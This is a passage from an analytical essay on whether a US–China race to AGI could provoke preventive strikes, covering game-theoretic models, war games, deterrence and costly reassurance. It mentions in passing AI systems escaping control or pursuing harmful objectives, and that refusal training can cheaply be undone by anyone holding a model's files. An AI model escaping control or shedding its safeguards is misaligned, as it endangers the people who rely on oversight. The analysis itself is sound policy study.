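Controls take time to work, however, and people evade them. They cannot remove chips that China already has or make its engineers forget what they know, so they would be of little use against a Chinese project that was months from AGI. Experts in Washington still disagree about whether to restrict China's access to the best chips, according to CNAS (2026). If the controls failed or a future government relaxed them, force could look like the only option left. Successful controls would also give China more reason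 to fear a permanent American advantage.

The leader could try to move faster instead. The Cipher Brief reports that the American defence secretary signed a strategy in January 2026 which states that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly. But as American models improve, others have better models to copy, so speed alone may not preserve a lead.

Moving faster is also dangerous. In a model published by RAND, the decision to accelerate is a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. The gravest risk is that people lose control of the AI, and Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes this more likely because competitors cut back on safety. A government that wanted to slow down without being overtaken might therefore see an attack on its rival as attractive. But the danger is a better reason to negotiate a slower pace,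 since an attack would probably end any cooperation on safety.

#### The leader has less to lose

The best reason to expect caution from a leader is that returning to parity would leave the United States about as secure as it is now, whereas a laggard may fear for its survival. In the worked cases, the leader would accept an 11 per cent nuclear risk if an attack had no other drawbacks, while the desperate laggard would accept 68 per cent.

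The argument fails if the leading state thinks it might fall behind its rival, not just lose its lead. Suppose American leaders saw a one in four chance that China would overtake the United States and put it at China's mercy, an outcome worth 10 on the earlier scale. Doing nothing would then be worth 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 10 = 62.5, and their critical risk would rise from 11 to 23 per cent. With other costs of 8, it would rise from 2 to 15 per cent.

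*Demonstrating Restraint* presents a similar idea in an appendix. In one of its games, a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage may be aggressive or restrained. An aggressive state worries that if it holds back, its rival will develop equally powerful AI. If it expects to lose more from this than from a war, it prefers an early war to holding back. With invented numbers, if it expected to lose 20 from a war and 30 from holding back, it would prefer the war.

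In that game the weaker state decides whether to fight, so the result shows when the leading state would welcome a war, not when it would start one. A government that does not mind a war is still dangerous, because it has less reason to avoid provoking one. But a war between the United States and China could be nuclear, and very few fears about the future would justify that risk.

#### Resistance at home

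Voters, legislators and officials might refuse to support an unprovoked attack on China, much as moral objections helped restrain American leaders during their atomic monopoly. When CNAS discussed possible intervention, the idea was widely criticised as reckless, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

Public opposition would do more to prevent an open war than to prevent a secret operation. A president could approve sabotage without telling the public, and President Trump ordered the June 2025 strikes on Iran without first asking Congress to authorise them. Voters might not hold a government even to a promise not to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* doubts that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

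Officials could also skip the usual checks if they thought time was short. In the exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, the more aggressive responses would have required bypassing the government's traditional processes, which give military advisers and diplomats a chance to point out that an attack might fail or lead to nuclear war. A president who expected China to have AGI within weeks might hear only from the few people who knew about the threat, and they would probably be the ones most convinced that it was real.

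## What happens when neither side knows who is ahead

A president deciding whether to attack a Chinese AI laboratory would want to know how close it was to AGI, and a Chinese leader would want to know the same about an American one. Both would have to guess, and they could be wrong about any of four things:

- who leads today;
- how fast the gap is changing;
- what a lead is worth;
- what the rival believes.

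A government can be right about one aspect of the race and wrong about others. American officials might know that their country has better models but not whether China is catching up, and a preventive motive depends on how the gap is changing. They might also judge the gap correctly and still overestimate what AGI would do for the country that had it.

### Why "ahead" has no single meaning

In late 2026 American models lead Chinese ones by some months on public tests. But these tests cover only released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best public Chinese model is six months behind the best public American one, and that American companies hold their models back for four months but Chinese companies for only one. The real gap is then 6 + 4 − 1, or nine months. If the Chinese companies held theirs back for six months,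 the real gap would be four months.

The United States also leads in computing power. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only a fraction of these machines and would miss any secret ones. It also counted computers by where they are located, so chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count towards another country's total.

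Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. Most of these machines repeat fixed movements, so the figures are better evidence of manufacturing strength than of advanced AI. But a country with that many automated factories could probably turn a new drone design into a large fleet sooner than its rival.

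The ranking by adoption depends on whether one counts users or their share of the population. An official Chinese agency reported about 515 million users of generative AI in mid-2025, more than the whole American population but only 37 per cent of China's. In an American survey that August, about 55 per cent of working-age adults said they used it. Wide adoption also doesn't guarantee that AI is used well. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon* (2026) cites a survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing AI agents that act on their own.

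JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a contest that has widened from models and computing power to a test of each country's government and economy. Analysts could therefore disagree about which country is ahead. The United States probably leads if AI is about to automate AI research, because computing power and unreleased models would then matter most, but China may lead if the outcome depends on who can mass-produce AI-guided weapons.

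Release dates also make it hard to tell how fast the gap is changing. Suppose American models improve steadily, and every six months a Chinese company releases a model that matches what the Americans had six months earlier. On each release day, the gap is six months. It then grows to nearly twelve before the next release cuts it to six again. Neither side has sped up or slowed down, but an American official who saw the gap halve overnight might think China was catching up fast.

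Governments know even less about what a lead is worth. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders and found deep uncertainty about the technology. They conclude that people can still hold radically different, often incompatible, views of how AI will affect security. CNAS considers ways the United States or China could lose as well as gain power as AGI emerges. So a government might risk war over a lead that turned out to be worth little.

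A rival's beliefs are the hardest to observe, partly because governments have reasons to mislead each other. A state that is ahead may hide its progress to avoid an attack, while a state that is behind may exaggerate its progress to deter an attack.

### What each side might believe

The table shows the main danger for each combination of beliefs about who is ahead in AI.

| | China thinks it is ahead | China thinks it is behind |
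|---|---|---|
| **United States thinks it is ahead** | Both demand too much in a crisis | China fears an American monopoly, and the United States fears losing its lead |
| **United States thinks it is behind** | The United States fears a Chinese monopoly, and China fears losing its lead | Each fears the other's monopoly |

The United States and China could still go to war even if they agreed about who was ahead, because a commitment problem can cause war without any misunderstanding. The danger might be greater if they agreed that China was ahead than if they agreed that the United States was, because the United States would have the most to fear and also has the larger nuclear arsenal and the forces to strike almost anywhere.

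If both governments think they are ahead, neither has reason to attack out of desperation, but they may be unable to settle a dispute. Suppose they are arguing over something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and each thinks its better AI gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects a war to leave it with 60 (70 minus 10), and no division of 100 gives both of them 60. Overconfidence prevents a settlement only if it raises their combined expectations by more than the combined losses from war. Nuclear war would bring such large losses that overconfidence is far more likely to produce a limited conflict than a deliberate nuclear one.

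Certainty about an opponent's military strength promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but leaders and their advisers often treat their information as more precise than it is. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that this happens most when the people who run a country's diplomacy don't help make the estimates, and when leaders have no combat experience. Estimates of a rival's AI could easily suffer from the first problem, because engineers and intelligence officers would produce them and few diplomats could challenge them.

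Both governments can also think they are behind. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes something close to this in the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories made missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Khrushchev knew he was bluffing, so for several years many Americans wrongly thought the United States was behind while Soviet leaders knew the Soviet Union was. Neither side attacked, and the United States instead built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

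Two governments can use accurate figures and each conclude that its own position is getting worse. Suppose American analysts track AI models and see their country's lead shrink from ten months to six, while Chinese analysts track computing power and see the American total grow from five times China's to eight times. These numbers are invented, but both trends could be true at once. Washington would then fear losing its lead while Beijing feared it could never catch up.

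A race in which neither side knows who is ahead could be harder to resolve than an ordinary power shift. In Fearon's model, the rising state can sometimes avoid war by making concessions. If neither government thinks its country is rising, neither sees a reason to make them.

### Attacking a programme that may not exist

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains how uncertainty can lead a state to attack another that is not arming. It points out that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment, not economic growth. If such investments were always visible, the threat of preventive war would deter them and peace would hold. But a state that can arm in secret may hope to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

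In a simplified example with invented numbers, one state can secretly build a weapon, which lowers its payoff by 12. If it succeeds, it takes 50 from its rival. The rival's spies have an even chance of discovering the project. The rival can stop any project by attacking, but this lowers its own payoff by 10 and the target's by 20.

The rival will attack if its spies find a project, since losing 10 is better than losing 50. If they find nothing, the rival cannot always make the same choice. If it never attacked without evidence, the other state would gain by building. If it always attacked, the other state would have no reason to build, and there would be nothing to attack. The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable, with the other state building a third of the time and the rival attacking 20 per cent of the time when its spies find nothing.

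Half of all secret projects escape discovery, so when spies find nothing, there is still a one in five chance that the rival has one. That is just enough to make an attack worthwhile, because the expected benefit (0.2 × 50 = 10) equals the attacker's loss from attacking. But four out of five attacks made without evidence would hit a state that had no project.

Mistaken attacks become more common when the attacker loses less by attacking. If the rival lost only 5 by attacking, the other state would build less often, and nine out of ten attacks made without evidence would be mistaken. The overall chance of a mistaken attack would rise from 13 to 16 per cent. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their own model, where more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq. A leading state could therefore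 become more likely to attack by mistake if its AI let it carry out sabotage or air strikes with smaller losses.

Better intelligence helps in this example. If the spies had a 55 per cent chance of discovering a project, building would not be worthwhile even if the rival never attacked without evidence, and the danger of a mistaken war would disappear.

The theory only partly fits an AI race. Debs and Monteiro consider one state that might arm and one that might attack, whereas the United States and China could each do both. The state that might arm can also choose not to, but neither country is about to stop developing AI, which companies build for commercial reasons. A government would know that its rival had an AI programme but would have to guess what the most advanced systems could do. If nuclear retaliation made an attack cost more than 50 on this scale, the rival would hold back even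 with proof.

### Waiting until a breakthrough looks close

A government prepared to attack still has to decide when. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that can invest in a nuclear weapons programme and a rival that imperfectly observes its progress. If the two cannot reach a deal, the rival waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks.

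The observing state has a reason to wait because its rival's programme might collapse without an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacking would do the observing state 30 units of harm, a finished rival weapon would do it 50, and the programme has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year. Waiting a year avoids an average of 0.10 × 30 = 3 units of harm, but it also risks a finished weapon, which is 20 units worse than an attack. The state should therefore attack once the chance that its rival finishes within a year exceeds 3/20, or 15 per cent.

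The state has to act on an estimate of that chance. If it believes the figure is 20 per cent when it is really 5, it starts a war too soon, and perhaps one it never needed. If its estimate is too low, it may wait too long, as any American planner would have done who trusted the official forecast that the Soviets would get the bomb in 1953. In Bas and Coe's model, surprise breakthroughs, crises over suspected progress and mistaken wars all depend on when the programme happens to advance and when the rival happens to find out.

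Bas and Coe also find that a nuclear programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most historical confrontations of this kind developed and ended. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does. A report that a rival was six months from AGI would therefore be more dangerous than a report that it was spending heavily on AI.

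In a contest that lasts for years, better monitoring can backfire. Bas and Coe conclude that efforts to delay nuclear programmes or watch them more closely may encourage states to start them. This is plausibly because a government that trusts its spies to warn it in time can wait before acting, which makes the early stages safer for its rival. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that a policy that discourages one country may encourage another.

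Nuclear programmes have a clearer end point than AI. In Bas and Coe's model, no war occurs once a state has nuclear weapons, because its rival then always offers a deal that it accepts. By contrast, a rival could still be tempted to attack after AGI arrived, because experts could disagree about whether a system was AGI, and its owner might need years to turn it into military power. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees no obvious threshold at which to attack, and fears that rivals would scrutinise each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

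### When knowing more makes a race riskier

A state that learns of a rival's progress can race harder instead of attacking. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states competing to build a powerful but dangerous technology, where each must choose between working faster and working more safely. The model covers disasters caused by the technology itself, such as an escaped pathogen or AI with harmful objectives. Neither state can attack the other, so the model bears on nuclear war only indirectly. A government that saw its rival neglecting safety would have another reason to interfere.

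In the model, states' behaviour depends mainly on enmity and decisiveness. Enmity, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much a state minds its rival winning. Decisiveness measures how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to win it.

Learning how capable the rival is can reduce the danger or increase it. States compete less if they find a large gap in capability, but neglect safety to win if they find a small one. If the state with the better performance is certain to win, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.9 removes the risk, a gap of 0.45 leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 leaves a 90 per cent chance.

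Secrecy can make such a race safer. If each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 3, the formulas give an average disaster risk of 27 per cent when both capabilities are public, but only 13 per cent when each state knows just its own. The risk is lower under secrecy because a capable state assumes it is probably ahead and so can be careful.

Openness becomes safer when luck plays a larger part. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the threshold is a decisiveness of 6, below which openness is safer. At that level, a state with a performance lead of 0.5 still wins about 95 per cent of the time, so openness is riskier only when the better performer is very likely to win. They also find that states are never worse off if they do not know even their own capability, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them.

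Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the space race. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower gave new priority to a repeatedly delayed American satellite project, and the United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race. These examples show how the theory could work, but they do not test it, because other differences between the cases could explain what happened.

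In the basic model, only the winner's safety matters, but both sides in an AI race train and test advanced systems. When the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, each state's caution sets it back as much as before but provides only half the protection, so both become less careful. If neither knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, safety can be up to 45 per cent lower.

### Whether ambiguity is the greatest danger

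Kreps, in her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, thinks uncertainty is more dangerous than AI's growing power. She draws on Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe. The dilemma is worse when neither can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. AI adds to the problem because much of the progress is in data, code and private computing clusters, which outsiders cannot count as they count missiles. Kreps compares the period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when she thinks deep uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

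Kreps's argument that faster progress could be safer depends on some optimistic assumptions. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years and assumes that governments will be able to observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She also sees AGI mainly as a forecasting tool that could warn leaders how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions. But if governments expected a secret project to produce a decisive weapon within a year or two, faster progress would give them less time to find out what their rival was doing. Kreps acknowledges that openness is risky for a state whose rival keeps its progress secret.

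The Cuban missile crisis does not fit her comparison well, because both governments knew by then that the United States was ahead. Each misjudged how far the other would go.

In *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (July 2025), Mueller writes that uncertainty about what AGI will be like could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but that leaders who cannot tell how large or how close the danger is may also be reluctant to take great risks.

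Which effect is stronger depends partly on what leaders are unsure about. If they are convinced AGI will be decisive, not knowing how close a rival is makes every month of waiting seem dangerous. If they doubt AGI will be decisive, the rival's exact progress matters much less, and a desperate laggard would accept far less nuclear risk.

Doubt may be less likely to prevent small acts than major attacks. A government that would not bomb a laboratory on uncertain evidence might still sabotage it as a precaution, especially if it expected to avoid discovery. A victim that discovered the sabotage could easily mistake it for the start of a larger attack. Mueller's view therefore seems more accurate for a deliberate major attack, but Kreps has good reason to worry that smaller acts could escalate.

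### How people decide in exercises

Predd and colleagues describe six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the American president. In the first turn, intelligence agencies reported that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI.

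Participants first had to decide how much to believe these claims. China's timetable might be unrealistic, and the company had an interest in exaggerating its success. Participants also disagreed about how a Chinese AGI would threaten the United States. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first country to develop AGI would keep its advantage.

Many of the participants' proposals were peaceful, such as investing in AI companies, relaxing energy rules and giving laboratories access to classified data. Those who worried more about China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

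Participants who saw an advantage in being first favoured more aggressive responses that bypassed the government's usual processes. Bypassing those processes could exclude diplomats, and according to Schub, leaders overrate their information when diplomats are absent.

Two Moonshots shows how beliefs about AGI can shape advice, but not how often a government would use force. All the participants advised the American side, so nobody had to make China's decisions. Six discussions of one scenario are also a small sample. Girven says RAND plans to report on other scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise, and eventually to combine the findings.

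In another game, Intelligence Rising, players compete as governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The companies tend to emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally, so a government may misjudge its own country's programme as well as its rival's.

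Participants in Two Moonshots often responded to uncertainty by asking for better information. Players in Intelligence Rising could also wait for better information, but their rivals could keep advancing in the meantime.

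## Whether promises, protection or threats reduce the motive to strike

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways a government can discourage a rival from attacking its AI programme. It can protect the programme so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or make peace more attractive by reassuring or rewarding the rival.

Each approach changes a different quantity in the critical-risk formula. Protection lowers s, the chance that an attack works. Non-nuclear threats raise k, the attacker's losses other than those from nuclear war. Reassurance raises F, the value of not attacking. A threat of nuclear retaliation leaves a rival's critical risk unchanged but makes the actual risk more likely to exceed it.

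The table applies the three approaches to two governments from the earlier cases, each facing other costs of 8. The laggard is certain it will end up at its rival's mercy, and the leader sees a one in four chance of that happening to it. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Laggard's critical risk | Leader's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 15% |
| Protection halves the chance that an attack works | 20% | 2% |
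| Threats double the other costs, to 16 | 33% | 4% |
| Reassurance halves the chance of ending up at the rival's mercy | 14% | 8% |

Protection and threats leave both governments with little to gain from an attack. But the laggard would still run a serious risk for a small gain, because it has so little to lose. Reassurance works best on the laggard because it reduces the fear behind the attack. In practice, though, halving a government's fear is probably much harder than doubling the losses it would expect from an attack.

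### Protecting AI programmes

A state can protect its AI program by shooting down incoming missiles, concealing its most important sites, strengthening its computer security, or spreading the work over several places, including allied countries. American AI is already hard to cripple, so these measures would probably make more difference in China, where they would discourage an attack by the side leading the race.

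Protection is expensive, and most of the money has to be spent before anyone knows whether an attack will happen. Strict security also slows research, so companies racing to be first may resist it. A rival can still attack anything left unprotected.

Mueller adds that protection does little to deter an attack when its other costs are close to zero. The secure laggard in the earlier cases would not attack at all if other costs were 8, but with no other costs it would accept a nuclear risk of nearly 2 per cent for an attack with only a one in 20 chance of success.

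He considers many protective measures, such as building a spare data centre, fairly safe because they add little offensive power. Hiding a programme is riskier, because a rival cannot tell whether the state hiding it fears an attack or is secretly seeking dominance. In the earlier example of a state that might be building a weapon in secret, spies had a 50 per cent chance of discovering a project. If concealment cut that chance to 40 per cent, the overall chance of an attack on a state with no project would rise from 13 to 32 per cent.

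Hardening can also encourage an earlier attack. If China expected the United States to move its main AI projects into well-protected sites within two years, any Chinese leader considering an attack would have a reason to order it before the move was complete.

Mueller's first approach also includes destroying a rival's means of attack before it can use them. This is itself a preventive attack, and he warns that it could trigger a major war. American sabotage of Chinese missile units, for instance, might look like the start of an attempt to disarm China.

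### Threatening retaliation

The threat of retaliation in kind deters a leader more than it deters a desperate laggard, which might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry. To deter the laggard, the leader would have to threaten something else the laggard values, such as its ports. But a threat to bomb ports in response to a cyberattack is harder to believe, because carrying it out would escalate the conflict.

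A government can make a threat more believable by stating publicly which acts it will punish. Mueller points out that this may encourage a rival to do anything just short of those acts. Leaders also dislike giving up their freedom to choose a response, and in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats.

Covert attacks are especially hard to deter. If an attacker expects a three-in-four chance of escaping a punishment of 16, the threat adds only 4 to k. Better methods of tracing sabotage would help, and Mueller considers them clearly desirable because they don't make anyone else less safe, whereas the forces needed to carry out a punishment could also be used to strike first.

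Game theorists disagree about whether the sabotage threatened under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the stand-off described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, makes sense. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In this version, both countries choose sabotage because each does better by acting against the other, even though both would gain from cooperating and cooperation would produce the most economic growth. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country.

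Cooperation is easier to sustain when two states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other later for cheating. That incentive to cooperate would disappear if both expected the first state with AGI to become too powerful to punish.

### Why a leader's promises are hard to believe

The United States could promise not to use AI to threaten China's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, gives two reasons China might not believe that promise.

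They call the first the power shift problem, which is the commitment problem applied to AI. In their basic model, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. To use invented numbers, if the penalty is 20, the promise is believable when the gain is 10, but not after AI raises the gain to 50.

The second is the type shift problem, which is that a government's intentions can change. A cautious president may lose an election, or become more ambitious once domination looks possible. In the model, the rival refrains from attacking only if

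p ≤ c/V

where p is the chance that a restrained leader becomes aggressive, c is what a preventive war would cost the rival, and V is what it would lose by being dominated. If war would cost 20 and domination 100, the rival will tolerate at most a 20 per cent chance that the leader changes. If war would cost 40, it will tolerate 40 per cent. Fear of retaliation therefore makes a rival willing to rely on a weaker promise.

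#### Paying to be believed

A government can back up its words with a costly signal, an action burdensome enough to give evidence of its intentions or change its incentives. Patell and Guest examine four kinds, which differ in when the burden falls and whether it depends on the government's later behaviour. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
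|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Scrapping a weapon | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding AI safety research every year | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | Nobody may be willing or able to punish it |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | A deposit held abroad | The deposit may be worth less than domination |

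Sunk and instalment costs are weak evidence of a leader's intentions because an aggressive leader has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid being attacked before its AI is ready. It can accept these costs, wait until it is strong enough, and then break its promise. Tying its hands could change what it does later, but only if voters or other countries would punish it for breaking the promise.

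Patell and Guest find deposits more promising. The United States could keep many of its advanced chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked China, the host could seize or destroy them. For this to deter an attack, the host would have to be independent enough to act, and the United States would have to value the chips more than anything it could gain by domination. An aggressive United States might also try to recover the chips by force, but it would then have to move against China and the host at the same time.

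### Putting domination out of reach

The strongest reassurance would be to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, developers might build AI that could not design decisive weapons, or that refused every request to design them.

Nobody can currently guarantee that an AI system will always refuse, and anyone with access to the model's files can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. Even a reliable system might help produce a more dangerous successor, or make scientific discoveries that other people turn into weapons.

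China would also have to verify the guarantee. Its inspectors would need to know what the declared American systems could do and be confident that there were no secret ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that intrusive inspections could expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Inspections meant to reassure China might therefore alarm the United States by helping China catch up.

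Another idea is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Such weapons would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, because China would still fear the rest. They would also need to detect an attack reliably, and each government would have an incentive to propose a detection test that it secretly knew how to fool. A weapon that switched itself off outside a permitted area would be simpler, since it would only have to detect its own location.

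Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept their most far-reaching proposals today. More modest steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers train AI to follow, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. Even these need careful drafting. A 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's role covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A fast, automated first strike might not meet either condition.

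Reassurance can also reveal too much. If Congress announced stricter oversight of secret AI weapons, Chinese analysts might conclude that such weapons were coming soon. Patell and Guest expect the benefits of such an announcement to outweigh this risk, partly because it would be weak evidence of a decisive capability.

### When an imperfect promise is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that realistic doubts about American power or intentions would make China easier to reassure. In the earlier example, if China is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it will tolerate at most a 20 per cent chance that American leaders would use it to dominate China. If China sees only a 40 per cent chance of the United States gaining the advantage, it will tolerate up to a 50 per cent chance that they would do so, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The promise also needs to last only until China catches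 up or finds another way to protect itself.

This is a good argument for making modest promises early, while Chinese leaders still doubt that AI will be decisive. It also supports Mueller's advice that a leading state should not exaggerate what AGI could do. He concedes that the American government has limited influence over such claims, because AI companies attract investment by making bold predictions.

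But the US government's own statements also make reassurance harder. According to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, the National Security Strategy declares that AI "will decide the future of military power". Quaranto, a writer on peacebuilding, notes that the defence secretary's January 2026 strategy promises to accelerate American "military AI dominance". The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes a policy of moving as fast as possible while denying China advanced chips. Mueller expects foreign governments to believe actions over words when the two conflict, so Beijing would probably doubt a pledge of restraint unless some of these policies changed.

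### The leader's own fear

A promise from the leader may reassure the laggard without making the leader feel safer. In Patell and Guest's model, the leader's fear that the laggard will catch up also makes an aggressive leader's promise harder to believe. If the leader would gain 50 from domination and expects to lose 30 by holding back, the penalty for breaking the promise must be at least 80 for the promise to be credible, compared with 50 without that fear.

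Chinese promises could reduce this fear, but many Americans would not trust them. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, argues that Beijing favours international controls on AI partly because it intends to cheat. An official who believed this would see a Chinese offer of mutual restraint as another reason to worry.

#### Preparing to ride out a breakthrough

A state has less reason to attack if it expects to survive its rival's success. In the AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AGI develops and to keep future options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

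This approach changes two quantities in the formula. A more resilient American industry would lower China's chance of a successful attack, and better defences against Chinese AI would raise the value of not attacking for the United States. If such preparations raised the value of being overtaken from 10 to 50 on the earlier scale, the leader's critical risk would fall from 15 to 7 per cent. If the laggard could make itself equally safe, its critical risk would fall from 57 to 2 per cent.

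The United States would therefore benefit if China were confident that it could survive an American breakthrough. Some American preparations could weaken that confidence. For example, a missile shield built to stop AI-guided weapons might also make Chinese leaders doubt that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

#### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr combines protection with reassurance in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He calls his proposal Resilient Equilibrium and gives it four parts:

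- formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress, along with greater openness;
- better intelligence about foreign AI programmes and dangerous uses of AI;
- enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind;
- AI infrastructure and a wider society that can withstand attacks and accidents.

Mazarr's proposal depends mainly on resilience, because he thinks there is too little trust for promises to be enough. He wants each side to be sure that it could still retaliate after an attack on its AI. He thinks the same certainty about nuclear retaliation kept the Cold War peaceful.

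Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one country could seize control. He thinks the greater dangers along the way will be separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system escaping control. Bombing a rival's laboratories would not prevent most of these incidents.

If AI progress is gradual, resilience and modest promises could be enough, because states can adjust to slow changes in power. If progress is sudden, a frightened government would be most tempted to break a pledge not to attack. Resilience would still help, because it does not depend on trust.

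The parts of the plan can also conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse some of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China followed the same advice, each country would know less about the other. Investment meant to keep one country from falling behind could look to the other like an attempt to pull ahead.

Chinese attitudes may already be changing. In February 2026, Mazarr wrote that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not expect China to face a serious strategic disadvantage soon. That September, Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reported that China's state security minister had written that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Fear of cyberattacks is still very different from fear of conquest, and China could reduce its fear of cyberattacks by protecting its power grids and computer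 networks, without having to trust an American promise.
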